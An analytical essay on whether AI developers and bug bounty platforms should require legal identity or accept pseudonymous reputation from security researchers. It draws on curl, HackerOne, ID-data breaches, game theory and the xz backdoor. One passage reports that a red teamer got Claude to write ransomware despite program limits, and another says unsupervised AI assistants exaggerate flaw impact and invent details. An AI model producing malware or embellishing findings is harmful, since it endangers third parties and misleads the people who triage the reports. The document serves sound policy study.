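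An ID check could in principle have helped honest newcomers here, because if each person can have only one verified profile, an empty record is much more likely to belong to a real beginner. But HackerOne didn't introduce its rule until months after Node.js made the change.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, has kept its public program open to newcomers. It also sets a signal threshold, but says people below it get up to four initial submissions. HackerOne's own rules allow three. GitHub introduced a private VIP program for researchers who have found one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium ones or seven low ones. VIPs get at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public program, and $1,000 instead of $250 for a low-severity one.

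GitHub's VIP criteria are based on a bug hunter's findings rather than her credentials. She can triple her pay for critical flaws by finding one, without telling GitHub her name. HackerOne now has to verify her because GitHub's program runs there, but the same requirement applies to someone reporting her first minor bug.

### How curl took away the money

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried to discourage false reports by ending the project's bug bounty at the end of January 2026. In a statement reported in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

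According to a summary of Stenberg's posts by the website coclaw, the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws since 2019 and had cost a little over $100,000, or roughly $1,200 per flaw. But by July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Three or four people typically spent between half an hour and three hours each on a report. At those rates, the team would spend between 30 and 240 hours for every real flaw, so the staff time had probably become more expensive than the rewards.

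The project also threatened people who sent bad reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a warning that begins, "We will ban you and ridicule you in public if you waste our time." Public ridicule might frighten someone with a reputation to protect, under either a legal name or an established handle, but it would have little effect on people with throwaway accounts, who were presumably a large part of the problem.

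Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, and he didn't object to AI as such. Banning AI-written reports would have excluded those. Ending bounty payments mainly discouraged people who were only interested in the money, though it may also have discouraged some good bug hunters who do this for a living.

Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Since curl no longer pays, a pseudonymous researcher should be able to report a flaw there without showing a passport, though she would receive only credit for it.

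### Scores and better reports on other platforms

Other platforms also score hackers by their findings. Cantina gives 5 points for a confirmed high-severity flaw, takes away 3 for a rejected report and 5 for spam, and then adjusts most scores for the quality of the writing. Intigriti ranks people by reputation points and displays the most serious flaw they have reported in the last 90 days.

Veriff, the identity verification company that checks passports for HackerOne, has its own bug bounty on Intigriti. The program accepts only approved researchers because Veriff's systems hold sensitive identity data. Its page on Intigriti asks applicants for their platform profile, a short summary of their experience and examples of valid findings, but not for a passport. Intigriti or Veriff may check identities later, but Veriff apparently wants to see applicants' past work first.

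YesWeHack, another bounty platform, has tried to improve the reports themselves by publishing a free plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The plugin helps hunters organise a finding and notice missing evidence before they submit it. *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (pwnii, 2026), the article announcing the plugin, appeared under a handle and explains that an unsupervised AI assistant tends to exaggerate the impact of a flaw and make up details. The plugin should help careless people, who want their reports accepted, but it can't do much about people who don't care whether a flaw is real.

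### Receiving a report and granting a capability

A company can test a bug report without knowing who sent it. If the flaw is real, the company can fix it, and if it isn't, the company has lost a few hours. The person who found the flaw might also exploit it, but she knew about it before she sent the report, so refusing to read the report wouldn't make the company any safer. Vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) can therefore accept reports from people they know nothing about.

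Unlike most bounty programs, an AI developer that reduces a model's safeguards for someone gives her the capability first and finds out later, if at all, what she did with it. The developer can look at her past reports, but those show what she did with the tools she had at the time. She may have been honest only because she had never had anything worth misusing. Some bounty programs, such as Anthropic's for jailbreaks, also involve this kind of access.

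HackerOne is much more cautious when customers have to give hackers access to their systems. Hackers in its Clear program often get internal access or login credentials, according to HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*. They must agree to background checks, which HackerOne may repeat, and they can't name a customer on social media without written permission. Some programs require them to send their traffic through HackerOne's gateway or label it so that the customer can recognise it. A good score gets a hacker considered for this work but isn't enough to qualify.

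Clear is therefore a better comparison for special access to AI models than an ordinary bug bounty, though the risks differ. A bank that lets a Clear hacker into its network has agreed to take a risk with its own systems, and it can cancel her credentials if something goes wrong. If someone uses an AI model with reduced safeguards to write an exploit, the victim will probably be a third party who did not agree to the risk, and cancelling the user's access won't take the exploit away.

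## What does a legal name secure, and what does demanding it cost?

Anthropic says it checks identities to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. OpenAI's reasons in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* are compliance, security and confirming that users are eligible, and it allows no exceptions. A legal name can help a company keep banned users from returning, deter misuse, enforce a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), meet sanctions and tax rules, and trace an incident. For most of these purposes, someone has to be able to identify the researcher, but it doesn't have to be the AI developer.

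### Making bans stick

An ID check helps a company recognise a banned user who returns with a new email address. Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic, could in principle tell Anthropic that it had seen a document before without sharing the name on it, so Anthropic doesn't strictly need the name.

Companies can also enforce bans without identity documents. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard for suspended researchers to open new accounts. Some people evade ID checks, so a ban tied to a passport can fail too.

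A lasting ban does more damage when the company has made a mistake. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. One, an artist, found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or justification. If Midjourney had tied the first suspension to his passport, it might have ended his research.

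ID checks can also help users keep their accounts. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, when Anthropic flags an account for possible fraud, it may let the user appeal by proving their identity, instead of banning them immediately.

### Deterring misuse

Someone who has shown her passport knows that the police can find her if she uses a model to commit a crime. This deterrent works whether the developer or its vendor holds her name, because a court can order either to produce it. It works best on people who have something to lose and live where a court can reach them, which describes an honest bug hunter better than a criminal abroad.

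In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Graham Helton, a red teamer, describes getting into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program within a few days in April. The approval email ruled out ransomware, but Claude wrote some for him when he tested it. His test shows that Anthropic was relying heavily on the threat of identification, at least until it reorganised the program in October. It doesn't show that criminals ignore that threat, because Helton wasn't planning to attack anyone.

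Helton suspects the checks may also protect Anthropic legally. US law made banks answerable for what criminal customers did with their money, and a bank couldn't defend itself by choosing not to investigate. If courts took a similar view of AI developers, a file of verified names would help Anthropic show that it had checked who its users were. Helton says he can't tell whether Anthropic's motive is safety or legal protection, but if it is legal protection, Anthropic would have a reason to keep the checks even if they deterred nobody.

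### Enforcing an NDA

If a researcher breaks an NDA, the company can sue her for damages or ask a court to stop her from disclosing more. It doesn't need her name to begin, because in the US it can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then subpoena a platform that has the defendant's name on record. A contract can generally bind someone who signs it under a pseudonym, provided she meant to be bound. An AI developer could therefore rely on HackerOne to hold the name, although this would be slower and would fail if HackerOne's records were wrong.

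A lawsuit can't make a published jailbreak secret again, and few hobbyists could pay damages for serious harm. The threat of a lawsuit matters more for newcomers, who don't yet have a pseudonymous reputation to protect.

### Sanctions and tax

The law gives companies a firmer reason to want a name when they pay someone. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces sanctions that forbid payments to listed people and to some countries. According to the law firm Cahill, OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, meaning regardless of what the payer knew or intended.

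The closest parallel to paying an unnamed researcher is paying a ransom. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) notes that ransomware gangs are often identifiable only by a wallet address, an untraceable email address and the malware they used, so victims generally can't know whether they are paying a sanctioned person. LexBlog quotes OFAC's warning that a payer may be liable even if it "did not know or have reason to know". But the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Ransomware Payment Risks* (2024) argues that strict liability doesn't cover every ransom paid to a sanctioned party.

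Sanctions law doesn't forbid a company from paying someone just because it doesn't know her name. But the company risks paying someone on a sanctions list, and it has a weaker case for leniency if it never checked, because OFAC considers whether a company had compliance controls.

Section 3406 of the US tax code requires a payer to withhold part of certain reportable payments if the payee doesn't provide a correct taxpayer number, according to the accounting firm RSM. TaxBandits' *The $2,000 Backup Withholding Threshold* gives the rate as 24%. A US hunter who earned a $5,000 bounty and refused to give her number would receive $3,800, and the other $1,200 would go to the IRS. The payer still has to report whom it paid, so withholding doesn't keep her anonymous.

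| US rule | When it applies | What the payer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Payments of any size to a sanctioned person | Refuse to pay |
| Forms 1099-NEC and 1099-MISC | Payments of at least $2,000 a year, up from $600 before 2026 | Report the payee and the amount to the IRS |
| Form 1099-K, for payment networks | More than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions a year | Report the payee and the amount to the IRS |
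| Backup withholding | Generally, a reportable payment to someone who hasn't given a correct taxpayer number | Withhold 24% |

UCSF's *IRS Updates 1099 Reporting Threshold Beginning Tax Year 2026* gives the thresholds for the first two forms, and KPMG (2026) describes the rule for payment networks. Networks get less leeway on withholding if the payee's payments were reportable the year before. The form a bounty platform uses depends on whether it counts as an ordinary payer or a payment network. This classification could matter a good deal, because few bounty hunters collect more than 200 payments a year. A researcher outside the US normally fills in the W-8BEN instead, which also requires her name and country.

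All these duties fall on whoever makes the payment. If HackerOne pays the hunter, the AI developer can meet the tax rules without learning who she is. In programs such as Anthropic's Defense Access, the researcher pays the developer, so tax reporting gives the developer no reason to ask for a passport. Sanctions are different because they restrict services as well as payments. But Anthropic and OpenAI usually serve ordinary users without asking for an identity document, so they presumably consider location and payment data sufficient for most people.

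### Tracing an incident

In April 2026 attackers broke into Vercel, a web-hosting company, through a breach at another firm and an employee's Google account. Helton reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected AI had made the attackers much faster. His suspicion doesn't identify the model or the account they used. A verified name is useful only after someone has connected an attack to particular conversations, which depends on the developer's logs, and the developer has no logs if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

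A developer that finds the account can close it without knowing whose it is, then give the police a reference number to take to Persona. The argument for letting the developer hold the name is that, in an emergency, it could tell the authorities at once whom to look for. That argument seems reasonable for access to the most dangerous capabilities, but weak when a bug hunter wants help confirming a flaw.

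### Identity documents leak

A company that checks identity documents holds data that thieves want. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach may have exposed photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord blamed a customer service contractor, 5CA, but Stahie (2025) reported in *Discord Data Breach* that 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems.

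The Discord breach is especially relevant to pseudonymous researchers because the affected support records could include a person's name, Discord username, email address and IP address. Many jailbreakers meet on Discord, and if one of them had sent an ID to the support team, a thief could have matched their handle to their face and legal name.

A much larger breach became public in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) described a criminal service offering scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses. The service used the journalist Brian Krebs's own license as its free sample. He searched for the licenses of friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine, all with timestamps close to dates when the owners confirmed they had travelled. Several of them had given their licenses to the car rental company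 Hertz. Krebs traced the scans to IDScan.net, a verification company that listed Hertz as a customer.

IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but told search engines not to list the page, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). A later filing put the number of people affected at 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). Some people may have had more than one scan among the 153 million on sale, as Krebs did, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

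Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* reports that clerks made the scans from physical cards that the owners handed them. The comparison with AI developers is therefore imperfect, since a researcher verified through Persona photographs her passport herself. But online vendors can make mistakes too. Cryptoast's *KYC : 1 milliard de données personnelles exposées* (2026) reports that IDMerit, which checks identities for banks and crypto companies, left about a billion personal records on the internet without a password. IDMerit secured the database after researchers alerted it.

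In a less serious incident in February 2026, three researchers known as vmfunc, MDLcsgo and DziurwaF found 2,456 of Persona's source code files on a public test site. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that the site held no customer data and that the files were a readable version of code every visitor's browser already downloads. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' post.

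The code did show outsiders more about what Persona can do with a document. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that Persona offers 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that these were options and customers wouldn't necessarily need them all. A researcher who shows Persona her passport therefore can't tell which checks Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen.

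It's also unclear how long the data is kept. Song said that Persona deletes biometric data immediately after processing it and other personal data within 30 days, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn ID verification partner Persona under fire for security concerns*. Cryptoast reports that some data can be kept for up to three years. These figures may apply to different customers, since at least one customer, Anthropic, sets its own retention rules for the data Persona holds.

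A stolen passport scan exposes a pseudonymous researcher to identity theft, as it would anyone, but it unmasks her only if the thief can link it to her handle. HackerOne has both the scan and the handle, and so does Anthropic if she submits her bounty profile with her application. If separate companies held them, a breach at either one would harm her much less.

### Courts, governments and employers

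The law can also require a company to give up a name, and the surest protection is for the company never to collect it. Anthropic's confidentiality promise has an exception for valid legal process. US courts give anonymous speakers some protection in civil cases. Since *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case, many courts have required the party that wants a name to first try to notify the speaker and show evidence for its claim. A demand for a name in a criminal investigation is harder to resist.

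Even researchers who behave well have reason to worry about governments. In October 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. The newspaper had told the state and delayed the story until the site was safe. Four months later, prosecutors declined to bring charges. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its maintainers, and the company hadn't promptly told the ministry.

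Employers may be a more common worry. An employee who jailbreaks models in her spare time could embarrass a company that her employer buys from or competes with, and some employment contracts restrict outside work. Some of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed worked at Microsoft or Google.

The reporter and the engineer were both publicly identifiable, so private verification didn't cause their trouble. A researcher who reveals her name only to Persona runs a smaller risk. But if the threat is her own government, a confidential record is dangerous once the government can demand it.

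### Harassment

Persona's own staff found that being named can quickly lead to threats. The post about the company's source code listed employees whose names appeared in comments in the code. About a day later, Song wrote to vmfunc that some of them, including interns and recent graduates, were receiving violent threats, and asked for the names to be removed. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026), vmfunc published the emails and explained the decision to take the names down, though copies already existed in a dozen places. The names had been public before the post, but the post gave strangers a reason to be angry with the employees.

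Song also had privacy concerns. After someone mocked him for having a verified LinkedIn profile without a photo, he replied, "It's dystopian that we want people to facedox themselves to everyone". He had proved his identity privately and saw no reason to show his face to the public. A bug hunter with a verified handle could make much the same argument. Persona thanked the three researchers by their handles and evidently didn't need their legal names to check that they were right.

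### People who can't pass

Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, but not temporary paper ones. This could exclude someone who is waiting for a replacement card or whose country isn't covered. The name on a valid passport can also differ from the name on a person's work, for example because they published under a name they had before marriage or a gender transition, or because their documents spell their name differently in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic advises that the name on the evidence should match the person, which causes trouble for these people as well as for those who use handles.

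A check can also fail for no visible reason. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user of OpenAI's forum recorded his browser's traffic during the check. OpenAI's system listed his account and plan as eligible before and after the check but recorded the verification as failed. He asked whether Persona had rejected him or OpenAI had stored the result incorrectly. Support staff repeatedly told him they couldn't override the result or allow a retry, though he had asked for neither. He conceded that his recording couldn't show Persona's final decision, so OpenAI may have been right to turn him down, but he had no way to find out.

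### What happened when websites required real names

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify people's identities, usually through their resident registration numbers, before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname, so the law required something close to a verified pseudonym, although it is usually called a real-name law.

Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of all comments to about 13% in the law's first year, according to widely reported figures from the communications regulator. These figures only compare before and after, so even that small improvement may have had another cause. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared posts on a large discussion forum before and after the law took effect. They found that abusive language dropped significantly overall, but not in every group of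 users.

In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two South Korean websites, Nate and Cyworld. In August 2012 the country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a law that required people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. The court found no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. It also objected that the law discouraged lawful speech, shut out people without a resident registration number and increased the risk of leaks.

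Evidence from a US news site favors lasting pseudonyms more directly. In *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2021) studied 45 million comments on the Huffington Post. At first, commenters could easily switch pseudonyms. The site then made them authenticate through Facebook but still displayed their usernames, and later it displayed their Facebook names instead. Comment quality, measured by the complexity of the reasoning, rose after the first change and fell after the second. The site changed other things too, and its audience may have shifted, so the naming rules may not explain the whole difference.

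Security research resembles online speech in some ways. Both attract people who contribute in their spare time and can easily stop, so an ID rule may drive some of them away. Both also involve criticism of powerful organizations. The risk of identity data leaking is similar because it depends on what the company stores, not why the company stores it.

The Korean results are a good reason to doubt that identification changes behavior much by itself, but they aren't enough to decide whether it is worth requiring for dangerous capabilities. Rude comments are often impulsive and visible to everyone, while someone who misuses a model to write an exploit has probably planned it and may leave no public trace. We also can't infer much from a small drop in abuse across millions of comments about a program in which one bad user could do great harm.

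### A safe harbor for researchers

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises to people doing good-faith research. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue them. It covers claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. The technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts, and to let them appeal if it happens anyway.

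In return, researchers would test only what the company's rules allow, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company wouldn't have the final say on who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues made this their most important legal condition, because Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

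Longpre and colleagues based their description of researchers' fears partly on informal discussions with peers. Those discussions included a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who had been too worried to start. They also suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers on a developer's behalf and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts.

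A developer's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and generating some kinds of images is illegal whatever the purpose. Governments would have to provide that protection. The US Department of Justice partly did so in 2022, with a policy that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research.

Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety in response to an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. Anthropic's safe harbor for security research rules out lawsuits but doesn't cover jailbreaks or protect accounts. Anthropic alone also decides whether a member of its cyber program has broken the rules and should lose access. Legal protection has therefore advanced further than protection from bans, though a ban is probably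 the more immediate worry for a jailbreaker.

Stronger promises from companies would probably make some researchers more willing to identify themselves. Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most account suspensions to keep the people involved anonymous, which suggests that at least some of them feared further trouble. If a company couldn't ban them for honest work, they would have less to lose by giving it their names. But a safe harbor doesn't protect against harassment, employers, governments or leaks, and people who use pseudonyms because of those risks would have little reason to give them up.

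A safe harbor can protect a researcher whose name the developer doesn't know. Longpre and colleagues' draft promise applies to "anyone conducting good faith research" who follows the rules, so it depends on conduct rather than identity. The developer can protect an account from suspension without knowing who owns it. The developer also promises that if somebody else sues the researcher, it will make it known that she acted in good faith. That promise is harder to use under a handle, because the lawsuit would use her legal name and she would have to reveal that the handle is hers.

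## Can a reputation earned under a pseudonym replace credentials?

A bug hunter's eight years of good reports under one handle give an AI developer evidence of her skill and past behavior. She would lose that reputation if the developer caught her misusing a model, so she has a reason to keep behaving well. A passport is no evidence of skill, but it exposes her to punishments that a handle doesn't.

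### What records and credentials can show

A long bug bounty record is very good evidence of a pseudonymous researcher's skill, because companies have tested the results. It also shows that she keeps at the work and has followed the rules, at least where someone would have noticed a violation. It doesn't show where she lives, who else pays her, or whether she shares the account with a friend.

A degree is decent evidence that a particular person once learned a subject, but it may be weak evidence that she can jailbreak a language model. Some of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had doctorates, but others had no degree. An employer usually knows an employee's legal name and roughly where she lives, and can sack her. But the employer may create a conflict of interest, for example if it competes with the developer. A passport shows a name, an age and a nationality, but not which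 country she is in.

| What a developer might want to know | Long record under a handle | Degree | Employer | Passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is she skilled? | Yes, in the work the record covers | Partly, and perhaps long ago | Partly | No |
| Does she stick at things? | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Has she followed rules before? | Yes, where someone was checking | Barely | If the employer will say | No |
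| Where is she? | No | No | Usually | Nationality only |
| Does she have a conflict of interest? | No | No | Partly | No |
| Does anyone else use the account? | No | No | Only if the employer controls it | No, though a selfie shows who took the check |
| Does she have other accounts? | No | No | No | Often, if the company compares documents |
| Would she show restraint with a more dangerous tool? | No | No | Perhaps, if she has had one at work | No |

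The question about restraint matters most for privileged access, and none of the four helps much in answering it. A passport makes it easier for a developer to ban and punish people than a record does, but it isn't better evidence of good character.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Online communities had trouble with disposable names long before they had to worry about AI. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news story about a woman who joined a chat group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found out and drove her away, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she moved on to another.

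Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game. In each round, every player meets a random partner. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leave and the same number of newcomers join. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

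If nobody can change names, honesty is easy to sustain. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved in the previous round, and cheat anyone who didn't. A player who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, unless she happens to leave first. But if players can change names freely, she can cheat and come back under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

The players could agree that everyone will stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, and for newcomers to put up with it until they have a history. If α is 0.1, established players have to do this in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A cheat who returns under a new name then loses, on average, exactly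 the point she gained.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than requiring dues from newcomers. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of the total value it could have had, which is about 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth leave. Honest newcomers face dues even though they have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have returned under new names.

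Bounty platforms also restrict newcomers. HackerOne limits unproven hackers to a few trial reports, and Node.js sends newcomers to a chat workspace. Without rules like these, which can look like snobbery, a new handle would be as good as an old one, and a banned hacker could return under another name and lose nothing.

Charging money for a pseudonym works badly when some people are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do, so any fee that deters the rich keeps the poor out. A paid plan for an AI model has the same weakness, because a price that a criminal gang would hardly notice might matter to a hobbyist.

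In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms," Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers," where an intermediary gives each person one lasting pseudonym per community. Members can't escape a bad reputation by changing names, and newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust. The other members never learn anyone's legal name. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, agree that accountability usually fails online because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous.

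The size of the community matters as well. If one identifier covered HackerOne, Anthropic and OpenAI, a researcher would lose much more by misbehaving at any of them. But a shared identifier would also link activities she might have good reasons to keep separate.

### One person with many handles

A developer can't solve the problem just by examining handles more carefully. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network meets. The paper is about computers that share work over a network, but much of its reasoning also applies to people.

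Suppose the network gives every new identity a task that takes up all of a weak computer's capacity. A computer with ten times that capacity can do ten tasks at once and pass as ten computers. If the network doesn't test all the identities at the same time, even the weak computer can pass as any number of computers by doing the tasks one after another.

A track record is a similar test. Building one takes skill and time, but a hunter with plenty of both can build a second under another handle, because nobody tests all the hunters at once. AI tools probably make this easier. Someone with good records under several handles could then split a harmful task between them so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

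Personal recommendations don't fix this. If a developer accepted anyone whom three approved researchers vouched for, an attacker with three approved handles could get as many more approved as he liked. The developer could require more references than any attacker has approved handles, but it can't know how many that is.

Douceur also points out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses. Similarly, a company that trusts a HackerOne profile is partly trusting HackerOne's passport check.

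His proofs cover what an attacker can do, but not how often attackers do it. Few people would spend another eight years earning a second set of confirmed reports just to have a spare pseudonym. The danger is greatest when someone can build a record quickly, for example with a few months of plausible posts.

### How much misuse could a reputation deter?

In Friedman and Resnick's game, cheating never gains a player more than 1 point, so modest dues for newcomers are enough to deter it. Someone who misuses an AI model could gain far more than they would lose by spending a few weeks as a newcomer.

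Let *G* be what a researcher would gain from misuse and *p* the chance that the developer detects it. If it does, she loses a reputation worth *R*. If someone can connect the account to her legal name, she also faces a penalty *S*, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of her job. Someone who cares only about money will behave if:

- *G* < *pR*, when she is known only by a handle
- *G* < *p*(*R* + *S*), when her legal name is on record

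As a made-up example, if *p* is 0.5, *R* is $60,000 and *S* is $200,000, the handle deters misuse worth up to $30,000, and adding the legal name raises the limit to $130,000.

| Researcher | What she could lose | Limit if the developer detects half of all misuse | Limit if it detects a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New handle | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Established handle | $60,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
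| Named beginner | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Named, with an established record | $260,000 | $130,000 | $26,000 |

On these numbers, a named beginner is easier to deter than a pseudonymous veteran, which fits how Anthropic and OpenAI treat them. But the ranking depends on how often detection leads to the penalty. If prosecutors and employers acted in only one in four detected cases, the named beginner's limit would fall to $25,000, below the veteran's $30,000.

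The detection rate matters at least as much as whether the researcher is named. A developer that detects a tenth of misuse has a weaker deterrent against a named veteran ($26,000) than a developer that detects half has against an unnamed one ($30,000). Better monitoring might therefore achieve more than collecting passports, though it also intrudes on privacy.

*R* is what the hunter would lose by starting again, not the work that went into her record, which makes it hard to estimate. A brilliant hunter could rebuild her record faster than a mediocre one could, so *R* may be smaller for the person who could do the most damage. Identity checks on bounty platforms increase *R* because a hunter who has lost her account can't simply open another.

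The calculation also assumes that the person misusing the account built it. A hunter who is giving up the work might sell her account for $10,000. The buyer can't lose more than he paid, so he would profit from any misuse worth over $10,000, even if he were sure to lose the account. Friedman and Resnick note, citing Tadelis, that such sales have one advantage, which is that someone who hopes to sell her name when she leaves has a reason to keep it clean until then. This doesn't help an AI developer much, because a criminal would want to buy a clean name.

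Even if she never sells, a reputation restrains her only while she expects to need it. If she plans to quit next month, *R* is close to zero and the handle deters almost nothing, while *S* would still deter a named person from misuse worth up to $100,000. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, which avoids this problem, but real people often do know and needn't tell anyone.

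*S* is less dependable across borders. If a researcher lives in a country that won't prosecute or extradite her, having her passport might add little more than a way to make a ban last. A developer could allow for this by asking where she lives, since neither a handle nor a passport shows that.

Many people also want something other than money. Someone with a grudge or a cause may accept losing both reputation and liberty, and an intelligence agency can pay its staff to build a reputation that it plans to sacrifice. Money is a poor measure of what honest people value, too. An unpaid alignment researcher might care intensely about a pseudonym that has never earned her any money.

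Finally, *G* is the gain to the person who misuses the model, not the harm to everyone else. Someone might earn $40,000 by selling an exploit that does millions of dollars of damage. In this example, she would risk her pseudonym's reputation for the money but not her legal name.

### The Linux kernel's "known identity"

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has long worked with contributors who use nicknames. Everyone who contributes code has to sign off on it, stating that the project may legally distribute it. From 2006, the instructions told people to sign with "your real name (sorry, no pseudonyms or anonymous contributions.)"

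On 26 February 2023 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, changed "your real name" to "a known identity" in the kernel's sign-off rule and removed its ban on pseudonyms. Anonymous contributions are still forbidden. Torvalds (2023), in *Documentation*, explains that the project needed sign-offs from people it "could check back with", and that he wanted to avoid scaring away people who go by a name they prefer. He also says the project had always accepted nicknames despite the rule, which makes the change less radical than it looks. Another kernel document still prohibited pseudonymous contributors until Askar (2025), in *docs*, corrected it.

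It isn't obvious what makes an identity "known". *What is considered a real name?*, a July 2022 message written under the old rule, argued that a name counted as real if friends could confirm it in court, even if it wasn't on any official document. A "cool hacker alias" used only for submitting code didn't count, because no witness could say whose it was. Discussing the new wording with conor, monsieuricon still thought that a judge must be able to establish who the contributor is, from witnesses if necessary. On that reading, a contributor can use a pseudonym in public as long as somebody knows who she is.

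Some other projects are more relaxed. Another mailing list message, *Re: Linux kernel DCO*, reports that Mesa, a collection of graphics software, had just made a developer known as Lina an official maintainer with commit access, which is permission to change the code directly. In *SubmittingPatches*, carlson proposed a patch for the version control program Git that would replace an instruction not to hide one's real name with the kernel's new wording.

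The kernel's rule mainly protects the project from disputes over who owns the code. It doesn't have to establish that a contributor is trustworthy, because other developers can read her code before they accept it. Accepting a kernel patch is therefore more like accepting a bug report than like granting privileged access to an AI model.

### How Jia Tan earned trust in xz Utils

Commit access is riskier because its holder can make changes without waiting for approval. In 2024 someone abused that access in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include.

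Lasse Collin maintained the xz project as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small patch, and more followed. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), these early patches seem fine even in retrospect. Starting in April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about how slow Collin was and pressed him to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role.

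Jia Tan had commit access by 30 December 2022. According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor hidden among files that looked like ordinary test data. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in on systems that used the software in a particular way, including versions of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora.

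Another identity, Hans Jansen, had supplied code that prepared the way for the backdoor. Securelist reports that Jansen disappeared for nine months, then returned to urge Debian to adopt the new version. The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and alerted Debian on 28 March. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, developers had probably caught it before anyone could use it.

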